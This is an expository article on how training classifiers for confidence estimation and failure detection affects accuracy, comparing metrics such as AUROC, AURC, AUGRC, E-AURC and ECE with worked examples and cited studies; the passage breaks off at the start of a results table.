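# Accuracy costs of training classifiers for confidence estimation and failure detection

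## Selective prediction, failure detection and how each is scored

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into animal species. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and with each prediction they output a number that users read as confidence. In selective prediction, the system answers when confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise, leaving the input to a person or to a slower and better system. This depends on failure detection, the task of telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones, which is also called misclassification detection or failure prediction. Failure detection concerns inputs that belong to one of the known classes. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of them, is a related problem with its own methods.

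Researchers have proposed many ways to train a network so that its confidence better separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. Most of these methods change the same weights that produce the predictions, so they can also change the network's accuracy. Whether better confidence reduces accuracy depends on how "better" is defined, because several common scores can improve while the classifier becomes less accurate.

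### From softmax to a rejection threshold

For an input $x$, the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that value is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made it the baseline for failure detection in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary networks on image, text and speech tasks and compared the MSP of correct and wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. But the same network's wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80%, so MSP is a poor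 guide to the actual chance of being correct.

After ten years, MSP is still the baseline new methods have to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) calls it the standard failure predictor, but points out that because it is a single number from the network's last layer, it can barely change even when an image's internal features are quite atypical.

A selective classifier adds a threshold $\tau$, an idea that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. It gives its prediction when the confidence $g(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Writing $e_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and $e_i = 0$ for a right one,

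$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i \,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

At full coverage the classifier rejects nothing, so its selective risk is one minus its base accuracy, the share of all test inputs it gets right. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots selective risk against coverage for a network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The network's error rate is about 29% at full coverage and about 6% when it answers only the half of the inputs it is most confident about.

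Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a network on German mammograms from two sites that had supplied no training data. Working alone, the network did worse than a single radiologist, finding 84.6% of the cancers against 87.2% and correctly clearing 91.3% of healthy exams against 93.4%. The researchers then used past records to simulate a scheme in which the network decided only the exams it was confident about and the radiologist read the rest. Compared with the radiologist alone, this raised the share of cancers found by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy exams correctly cleared by one point. The network also cleared 63% of all exams as normal, so the radiologist did not have to read them. Vara, where four of the six researchers worked, funded the study. *Nationwide real-world implementation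 of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* has since covered a system of the same kind in routine use, with more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. That system labels exams as confidently normal or confidently suspicious and offers no prediction on the others.

A network that is less accurate overall than a doctor can still help the doctor if its confidence identifies the cases where its predictions are reliable. A hospital might even prefer a slightly less accurate network if its errors were easier to catch. The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the score used to compare the networks.

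### Ten inputs and two models

In a hypothetical example, two models each classify ten test inputs, and the predictions are ranked from most to least confident. Model A is wrong at ranks 6 and 10, so its base accuracy is 80%. Model B is wrong at ranks 8, 9 and 10, so its base accuracy is 70%.

In failure detection, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct prediction gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Model A has eight correct predictions and two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs. The correct prediction has higher confidence in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. Model B gives every correct prediction higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.00.

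FPR at 95% TPR, or FPR95, uses a single threshold, set so that at least 95% of the correct predictions pass. It is the share of errors that also pass, so lower is better. For Model A, all eight correct predictions must pass, and the error at rank 6 passes with them. That is one of two errors, so FPR95 is 50%. For Model B it is zero. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats correct predictions as the positives, as we do here. Treating errors as the positives leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95, which would be 37.5% for Model A.

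Both measures favour B, and both ignore that B is wrong more often. AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, takes errors of both kinds into account: those the classifier makes and those the confidence fails to flag. Geifman and colleagues compute it as the average selective risk over all thresholds, and recent work such as *ShiftGuard* (2026) does the same:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

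where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions. Model A has zero risk up to rank 5, and then 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10. The mean over the ten coverages is 0.075. Model B has zero risk up to rank 7, and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, for a mean of 0.065. Lower is better, so B wins again, ten points of accuracy notwithstanding.

This happens because AURC weights errors by their rank. An error at rank $r$ raises the error rate at every coverage from $r$ inputs upwards, and raises it most when few inputs are covered, so it adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$ to AURC. Model A's single error at rank 6 adds 0.065, and Model B's three errors, all near the bottom of the ranking, add 0.065 in total.

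Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect. They replace selective risk with the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, accepted or not, and call the area under the new curve AUGRC. An error's weight then falls in a straight line with its rank. On the ten inputs, the mean accepted-error rate is 0.06 for both models: a tie. For large test sets AUGRC follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

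$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, both are errors or only one is an error and it has the higher confidence. The formula gives 0.050 for A and 0.045 for B. These values differ from the averages over discrete coverages because the sample is tiny. Averaging over $N$ discrete coverages adds $(1-\text{acc})/2N$ to the formula's value, which erases B's lead with ten inputs but is negligible with ten thousand.

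When Traub and colleagues scored 13 confidence measures on six real datasets, switching between AURC and AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a method had higher accuracy and AUROC than its rival but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly penalize a classifier for mistakes in the test set.

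A user who can refer only a fixed share of cases may care about the error rate at that coverage rather than any area score. At 50% coverage neither model makes an error. At 70% Model B still makes none, while A gets 14% of its answers wrong, so a clinic that can refer three cases in ten to a doctor should choose B. Both have an error rate of 12.5% at 80% coverage. At 90% A's error rate is 11% and B's is 22%, so a clinic that can refer only one case in ten should choose A. At full coverage the rates are 20% for A and 30% for B. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal in one experiment, where a method led at coverages of 50 to 70% and fell behind at 80%, but still got a good area score. *ShiftGuard* lists selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage next to AURC, which lets readers see such reversals.

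### Calibration is a different property

Everything so far uses only the order of the confidences. Calibration concerns their values: of the predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into $M$ equal-width bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

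$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns confidence 0.7 to every prediction has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, and no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct predictions. If Model B's ten confidences fell in equal steps from 0.995 to 0.905, its average confidence would be 0.95 against an accuracy of 70%. Its ECE with ten bins would be 0.25, but its AUROC would still be 1.00.

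The most common fix for poor calibration, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. This doesn't change the predicted class, and it can change the order of inputs by confidence only slightly, and only when there are more than two classes. For a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, Zhu and colleagues found that AUROC on CIFAR-100 went from 85.00% to 84.66% with the constant fitted on validation data, and to 85.01% with it fitted on the test set. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, also conclude from their analysis that a correction that only rescales confidence seldom changes which inputs the system rejects first.

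In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells and detected no significant difference in accuracy. Averaging improved the confidence ranking, cutting AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and raising the share of images the system could handle without error from 18.3% to 72.8%. But it worsened calibration, increasing ECE from 0.0247 to 0.0339. Ranking matters for deciding which slides a doctor should see, while telling a patient how likely a diagnosis is depends on calibration.

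Their averaged networks missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network missed 10, a difference that neither AURC nor ECE measures. AURC treats a missed abnormality and a false alarm as the same mistake. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves more generally that two systems with errors at the same ranks have equal AURC, no matter how much more harmful one system's errors are.

### When the classifier itself gets worse

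Training for confidence usually changes the classifier and therefore which predictions are wrong, so the confidence scores are tested on a different set of errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method's AUROC goes up if it lowers accuracy by adding errors that are easy to detect.

Model C has the same confidences as Model A on the ten inputs, but it also gets the inputs at ranks 8 and 9 wrong, so its errors are at ranks 6, 8, 9 and 10. C is a worse classifier than A, yet it scores better on failure detection. Its AUROC is 0.96, compared with 0.81 for A, and its FPR95 is half of A's.

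Model C also improves on E-AURC, or excess AURC, from 0.043 to 0.017, even though Geifman and colleagues designed this metric for comparisons between different classifiers. Even a perfect ranking has to accept the errors eventually, so AURC has a floor that depends on the base error rate $r$. The floor is approximately $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, or 0.0013 at 5% error and 0.050 at 30%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a model with high overall error therefore has a high AURC even if its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. E-AURC subtracts the floor, which leaves the area between the model's curve and that of a perfect ranker, as Rabanser and Papernot note.

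| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Does base accuracy enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy (higher is better) | 80% | 70% | 60% | – |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.96 | Only through which predictions are wrong |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 50% | 0% | 25% | Only through which predictions are wrong |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.043 | 0 | 0.017 | Yes, despite the subtraction |
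| AURC (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.129 | Yes |
| Mean accepted-error rate (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | Yes |

E-AURC also fails to isolate the quality of the ranking, which was its purpose. Random confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy, but their average AURC equals the error rate $r$. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking leaves an E-AURC of $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.25 at 30%. Some papers, including *When should we trust the annotation?*, therefore divide E-AURC by this value, so that random scores get 1 and a perfect ranking gets 0. Traub and colleagues are unconvinced by such rescaling because the metric still weights confident errors heavily.

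The table omits ECE because ranks alone do not determine it. An overconfident classifier's ECE gets worse if accuracy falls and confidence does not, but ECE can stay the same or even improve if confidence falls along with accuracy.

AURC and the mean accepted-error rate do penalise Model C, because turning a right answer into a wrong one without changing the order can only raise them. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the single score for failure detection because it judges classifier and confidence together, though three of them later joined Traub in criticising it. A combined score can, however, hide a loss of accuracy. Model B's AURC of 0.065 is better than Model A's, even though Model B is ten points less accurate.

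Zhu and colleagues report test accuracy alongside their measures of failure detection because researchers cannot "sacrifice the original task performance to improve the quality of confidence estimation". Someone who refers half of all cases to a doctor might dispute that as an absolute rule, but it is hard to fault as a rule of reporting. A comparison of two training methods should give base accuracy, AUROC and AURC together. Base accuracy shows any loss of accuracy, AUROC shows whether the ranking improved, and AURC shows whether the user is better off on average over all coverages.

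Each of the three should also be reported with its spread over repeated training runs, because many of the differences being compared are small. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and training adds more variation. Zhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.50% in one comparison and 87.75% in another for standard training of a WideResNet, a wider version of the ResNet, on CIFAR-100. Comparing AURC between papers also requires care, because Zhu and colleagues multiply it by 1,000, and Albzour and Lam compute the area slightly differently.

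## Whether better confidence must cost accuracy

If a classifier had the true probability of every class for every input, better confidence would never require lower accuracy. The same probabilities would determine both the best prediction for each input and which predictions to reject first. Real networks only estimate these probabilities, using limited data and a training loss that stands in for the error rate. Training for better confidence can therefore reduce accuracy in practice, and the likely size of the reduction depends on which part of the ideal case fails.

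### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and a rejection cost $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Answering with class $y$ has an expected cost of $1-P(y|x)$, so the cheapest answer is always the most probable class. That answer is at least as cheap as a rejection when its chance of being wrong is at most $c$. The result is Chow's rule, which Zhu and colleagues write as

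$$g^*(x) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_y P(y|x) \ge 1-c\Big]$$

where 1 means answer and 0 means reject. If rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier answers whenever the top class has a probability of at least 80%.

The reject cost affects only the threshold and doesn't change the best class for each input, so one classifier is optimal for every reject cost. This is the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible at full coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that it is also optimal for maximizing coverage at a given selective risk and for minimizing selective risk at a given coverage.

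Their proof also shows how accuracy can be lost. The Bayes classifier is one of many optimal solutions, because predictions on rejected inputs don't count towards selective risk and so "can be arbitrary". If a clinic always refers 30% of its scans to a doctor, for example, it doesn't matter how badly the network classifies those scans. An objective that scores only the accepted answers therefore doesn't protect base accuracy, though it doesn't require losing any.

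Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at $c=0.2$ it makes no difference whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. A user who may change the threshold later only needs the inputs ranked correctly by their chance of error. However, *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule performed poorly because the estimated probabilities had large errors.

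### How AUROC can rise when accuracy falls

Chow's rule gives the lowest risk at every coverage, but it does not give the highest AUROC. In a two-class task where half the inputs are clear (top-class probability 0.99) and half are ambiguous (0.6), the Bayes classifier picks the likelier class everywhere and is right 79.5% of the time. A second classifier deliberately picks the less likely class on the ambiguous half. If both classifiers are more confident about the clear half, the second is less accurate but has a higher AUROC.

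For the Bayes classifier, 49.5% of all inputs are clear and correct, 30% ambiguous and correct, 0.5% clear and wrong, and 20% ambiguous and wrong. Counting ties as one half, its AUROC is

$$\frac{0.495\times 0.20+\tfrac12\,(0.495\times 0.005+0.30\times 0.20)}{0.795\times 0.205}\approx 0.80$$

For the second classifier, the shares of correct and wrong predictions in the ambiguous half change places.

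| | Likelier class everywhere | Less likely class on the ambiguous half |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 79.5% | 69.5% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 1% | 1% |
| Selective risk at 75% coverage | 14% | 21% |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 20.5% | 30.5% |
| AURC | 0.070 | 0.101 |
| E-AURC | 0.047 | 0.048 |

The second classifier has a higher AUROC than the Bayes classifier, but its risk is no lower at any coverage and is higher at coverages above 50%. Its AUROC is higher because it makes fewer correct predictions with low confidence. The clear half accounts for 71% of its correct predictions, compared with 62% of the Bayes classifier's. Both classifiers have the same information about their errors.

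Accuracy and AUROC therefore trade off against each other even when the probabilities are known perfectly, but no user should want to make that trade. A training method that raises AUROC by five points and lowers accuracy by ten may have achieved nothing more than the second classifier did.

### Losses that reward true probabilities

The ideal case assumes that training leads towards the true probabilities. Minimising the error rate directly is computationally infeasible, so training minimises a substitute called a surrogate loss. The theory of proper scoring rules covers whether that loss is lowest at the true probabilities.

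A scoring rule $\phi(S,Y)$ assigns a loss to a vector of predicted probabilities $S$ when the label turns out to be $Y$. If the true probabilities are $Q$, the expected loss is $s_\phi(S,Q)$, and the excess over predicting the truth is

$$d_\phi(S,Q)=s_\phi(S,Q)-s_\phi(Q,Q)$$

The rule is proper if this excess is never negative, and strictly proper if it is zero only when $S=Q$. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, and it is strictly proper. Zhu and colleagues note that focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies confidently, is not strictly proper.

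A simple improper loss is one minus the probability given to the correct class. On both the clear and the ambiguous inputs, its expected value is lowest when the classifier gives the likelier class a probability of 100%. A classifier trained to the minimum of this loss would keep its accuracy of 79.5%, but it would be equally confident on every input, so its confidence could not rank correct predictions above errors and its AUROC would be 0.5.

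Even a strictly proper loss guarantees good ranking only at its minimum. Zhu and colleagues use a known decomposition to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to give different scores to inputs with different true probabilities. Let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same score $S$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[d_\phi(S,Y)] = L_{\text{cal}} + L_{\text{group}} + L_{\text{irr}}$$

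The calibration term $L_{\text{cal}}$ is the average of $d_\phi(S,C)$, the excess loss from predicting $S$ when the actual frequencies are $C$. The grouping term $L_{\text{group}}$ is the average of $d_\phi(C,Q)$, which is large when inputs with very different chances of error share a score. The irreducible term $L_{\text{irr}}$ is the average of $d_\phi(Q,Y)$, the loss that remains even if the classifier predicts the true probabilities. In the two-group task with cross-entropy, the irreducible term is 0.365. A classifier that gives the likelier class 0.795 on every input is perfectly calibrated but has a grouping loss of 0.143, for a total of 0.507. An overconfident classifier that gives 0.999 on clear inputs and 0.9 on ambiguous ones has no grouping loss but a calibration loss of 0.163, for a total of 0.527. The two have the same accuracy, but the overconfident classifier has an AUROC of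 0.80, the best possible for these predictions, while the calibrated one has an AUROC of 0.5 despite its lower training loss.

Lowering the loss, or the calibration term alone, can therefore make the ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues argue that several popular calibration methods do so by lowering confidence on all examples, which erases differences between easy and hard ones. A low grouping loss doesn't guarantee a good ranking either, because a score that ranked the inputs in exactly the reverse of the correct order would also have zero grouping loss.

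### Finite data and limited capacity

A sufficiently flexible network trained on cross-entropy would approach the true probabilities if it had unlimited data, but with a finite training set it can memorise the labels instead. As *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) explains, cross-entropy keeps pushing the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after the network classifies every training example correctly. A network that has memorised the ambiguous inputs will give nearly 100% probability to whichever label each of them happened to have. It also makes few mistakes on its training data, so methods that need examples of errors have little to learn from.

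Overfitting can harm both accuracy and confidence estimates, so a method that reduces it might improve both. *Towards Better Selective Classification* reports something similar for networks with a built-in option to abstain, attributing their good results to a classifier that generalises better rather than to the mechanism that selects which inputs to answer. Theory can't settle whether training for better confidence raises or lowers accuracy.

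Limited capacity, unlike finite data, can force a choice between better confidence and higher accuracy. For example, suppose logistic regression on a single feature $x$ predicts class 0 below a boundary and class 1 above it, with confidence that grows with distance from the boundary. Suppose also that 45% of inputs lie at $x=0$, where class 0 has a probability of 99%, and 10% lie at $x=1$, where class 1 has a probability of 99%. The remaining 45% lie at $x=3$, where class 1 has a probability of only 60%.

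The most accurate boundary lies between 0 and 1 and gives an accuracy of 81%. But the ambiguous inputs at $x=3$ are the farthest from any such boundary, so they get the highest confidence. With the boundary at 0.5, AUROC is 0.18, and 40% of the most confident 45% of predictions are wrong. Moving the boundary to 2 misclassifies almost all the inputs at $x=1$ and cuts accuracy to 72%, but it raises AUROC to 0.80 and lowers the error rate in the most confident 45% to 1%.

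Unlike the loss of accuracy in the two-group example, this one brings a benefit. It is worth accepting for a user who rejects half the inputs, but not for one who rejects none. The conflict exists only because the position of one boundary determines both the class and the confidence. A more flexible model would remove the conflict, as would adding a separate confidence score to the accurate classifier. Large image networks fit nearly all their training labels, so limited capacity is probably a smaller problem for them than overfitting.

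### Loss terms that pull in opposite directions

Many training methods add a confidence term to the ordinary loss. *Selective Learning* (2024) describes how the two terms conflict in calibration methods that reward entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Cross-entropy raises confidence in the correct label, while the entropy term lowers confidence on the same example. The paper's method applies the entropy term selectively, so that easy examples can keep high confidence and hard ones get less.

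For a single input, this conflict reduces the likelier class's margin, but that class still scores highest at the minimum of the combined loss. Accuracy can suffer because all inputs share the same weights, so a training step that lowers confidence on one input may move the class boundary for another.

Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) write in *Socrates Loss* that methods trained in two phases classify well but have less stable training and poorer calibration, while methods with a single loss train stably but classify less well. They propose a single loss with an extra "unknown" class and a penalty that changes during training, which gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration on four datasets.

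The most explicit argument for a conflict between accuracy and reliable confidence concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model generates answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

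Their analysis takes one question at a time. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $\varphi$ be the confidence attached to an answer, and let $q$ and $\bar R$ be their averages over the answers the model might give. The calibration objective is $-\ell(q,\bar R)$, where $\ell$ is a proper scoring rule. If the model is overconfident, the inner product of the accuracy gradient and the calibration gradient is

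$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)$$

The inner product is weighted by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the weights affect the output probabilities. The inner product is negative whenever right answers tend to have higher confidence, and a small step that improves one objective then worsens the other. Making right answers more likely also makes confident answers more likely, which raises an average confidence that is already too high.

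However, the derivation treats the accuracy target $\bar R$ as fixed, although the same step also raises it. If $\ell$ is squared error and the derivative includes this change, the inner product becomes

$$2\,(q-\bar R)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)\bigr]$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance. For an overconfident model, this expression is therefore never negative. Accuracy rises at least as fast as average confidence, so overconfidence shrinks or stays the same. The conflict in the theorem thus depends on holding the target fixed.

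The experiments are better evidence that a cost can occur than that it must. Two earlier methods that combined accuracy and calibration in one training objective improved calibration but were less accurate than plain reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues instead had the model write its confidence after its reasoning, and rewarded the two separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of plain reinforcement learning and beat the two combined methods by 4.3% and 3.2%. ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Both rewards still update the same network, so the earlier methods lost accuracy at least partly because of how they combined the objectives.

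### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot separate the effect of a classifier's low accuracy from the effect of its poor ranking of predictions. A perfect ranking accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one, so for a classifier with base accuracy $a$, accuracy on accepted inputs is 1 up to coverage $\kappa = a$ and $a/\kappa$ beyond that. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(\kappa)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy, and its area over all coverages is E-AURC.

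Even the Bayes classifier can fall far short of a perfect ranking. In the two-group task at 75% coverage, it is right on 86% of the inputs it accepts, while a perfect ranking would accept only inputs it classifies correctly. No training method can close this 14-point gap, because the inputs don't determine their labels.

For two classes, write $\eta(x)$ for the true probability of class 1 and $\eta_h(x)$ for the probability that the classifier's own prediction is correct. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of terms:

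- Bayes noise is the average of $1-\max(\eta,1-\eta)$ over the accepted inputs, the error rate that would remain with the best possible predictions.
- Approximation error measures how far the classifier's predictions fall short of the best ones on those inputs.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the average $\eta_h$ on the accepted inputs with the average on an equally large set that has the highest $\eta_h$.
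- Statistical error comes from measuring on $n$ test inputs and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A further allowance covers imperfect optimisation and test data that differ from the training data.

The printed formula for approximation error, the average of $|\eta_h-\eta|$, is wrong. When the classifier predicts class 1, $\eta_h$ equals $\eta$, so the term is zero even if class 0 was far more likely. When it correctly predicts class 0, the term is positive but should be zero. The mistake makes the bound false. If $\eta=0.4$ for all inputs and the classifier always predicts class 1, the gap at 40% coverage is 0.6, but the printed terms add up to only 0.4.

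Replacing the approximation error with the average of $\max(\eta,1-\eta)-\eta_h$ corrects the bound and gives 0.6. The corrected approximation error and the Bayes noise add up to the selective risk, so the bound holds without the ranking term. If these two terms are instead averaged over the inputs that a perfect ranking by $\eta_h$ would accept, their sum plus the ranking error equals the selective risk exactly.

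Under the repaired split, the second classifier in the two-group task has zero ranking error, like the Bayes classifier. Its approximation error at full coverage is 0.10, which accounts for all ten points of accuracy it lost.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the effects of noise and model capacity on "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They varied the noise from 0.1 to 1.5 and the model from logistic regression to a small neural network. More noise lowered the accuracy on accepted inputs, and more capacity brought it closer to the ideal curve. For CIFAR-100, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports the area of the gap to the ideal curve for networks of different sizes and three kinds of training. These include self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain examples during training and adds a class for abstaining, and an ensemble,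 which averages five separately trained networks.

| Network | Standard training | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

The gap shrinks with network size, but E-AURC also depends on accuracy, so this may not mean that larger networks rank their predictions better. This can be checked with results for Google's Gemma 3 language models from 2025. Between the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 68.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 59.6% to 74.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. E-AURC fell from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU.

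Dividing each value by the E-AURC of random confidence at the same accuracy removes most of that apparent progress. The normalized value is 0.35 for both models on ARC-Challenge, and on MMLU it is 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. The larger model made far fewer errors but was no better at ranking them, so accuracy rose substantially without making the ranking much better or worse.

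Noise had a stronger effect. The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Random confidence scores give an average E-AURC of at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so the model's ranking on the second group was at best slightly better than chance. Low agreement may reflect hard questions as well as faulty ones, so this figure isn't a measure of Bayes noise alone.

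Strictly increasing rescaling of a fixed classifier's confidence cannot reduce the gap, because it leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. The classifier still accepts the same inputs at every coverage, so AUROC and AURC stay the same. A method that gives many inputs the same new score, such as binning confidences, can lose part of the ranking.

Temperature scaling can still reorder a few inputs, because the MSP also depends on how probability is spread over the classes below the top one. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two inputs with logits $(-2,-3,-3)$ and $(0,-0.1,-3)$. The first has the higher MSP at a temperature of 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but the lower MSP at a temperature of 3 (0.411 against 0.428). On the three CIFAR-100 networks, temperature scaling changed the area of the gap by at most 0.001.

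A better ranking therefore needs information that the old score did not use. Rabanser and Papernot looked for such information by training a small extra network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its internal features. As training went on, this network gained almost no advantage over the ResNet's own confidence on CIFAR-10, but it gained a large one on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 features therefore contained information about errors that MSP did not capture, and using it to rank predictions would not change the predictions themselves.

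## Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Many training methods, including label smoothing, mixup, focal loss and penalties on the logits, are meant to correct this by keeping confidence down. Label smoothing and mixup can also raise accuracy, so both appear in many standard recipes for training image classifiers. None of the four directly rewards higher confidence on right predictions than on wrong ones. In tests they have often made failure detection worse, even where accuracy held steady or improved.

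### How each method lowers confidence

Ordinary training gives the labelled class a target probability of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss rises once confidence in the labelled class passes 0.91, so training stops pushing the logits further apart.

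Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples, $a$ and $b$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)\,x_b, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)\,y_b$$

Mixup blends two training images in a random proportion $\lambda$. A blend of 70% cat image and 30% dog image has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", which discourages the classifier from being fully confident on any blend of the two.

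Focal loss keeps the usual labels but shrinks the loss on examples the network already classifies confidently. If $p_y$ is the probability of the labelled class,

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

Focal loss with $\gamma=0$ is ordinary cross-entropy. At $\gamma=2$, an example with $p_y=0.5$ keeps a quarter of its cross-entropy loss and one with $p_y=0.9$ keeps a hundredth, so making the second prediction more confident reduces the loss very little. An $L_p$ logit penalty is less selective. It adds a multiple of the norm of the logit vector, $\|z\|_p = (\sum_k |z_k|^p)^{1/p}$, to the loss, which favors smaller logits and therefore more even probabilities.

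Lower confidence does not by itself harm failure detection. If the likelier class of an input in a two-class task has a true probability of 90%, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives that class 0.90. Label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ is lowest at 0.86, and focal loss with $\gamma=2$ at about 0.69. Under all three losses, an input with a lower true probability would get a lower value, so the ranking of inputs by confidence would stay the same. Any damage must come from real networks not reaching these minimums.

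### Testing calibration methods on failure detection

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods that improve calibration also help detect errors. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and averaged three runs of each. They held back 10% of the training images as a validation set for temperature scaling.

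In their extended 2024 audit, Zhu and colleagues used three of the four networks, changed the learning-rate schedule slightly and reported accuracy alongside failure detection. Their temperature-scaling comparison reused the baselines from the first version, so they report two different AUROCs for the standard WideResNet on CIFAR-100.

The methods did improve calibration. Focal loss, for instance, cut the ECE of a ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.057. The extended audit's other results for that network, with MSP as the confidence score, were:

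| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC |
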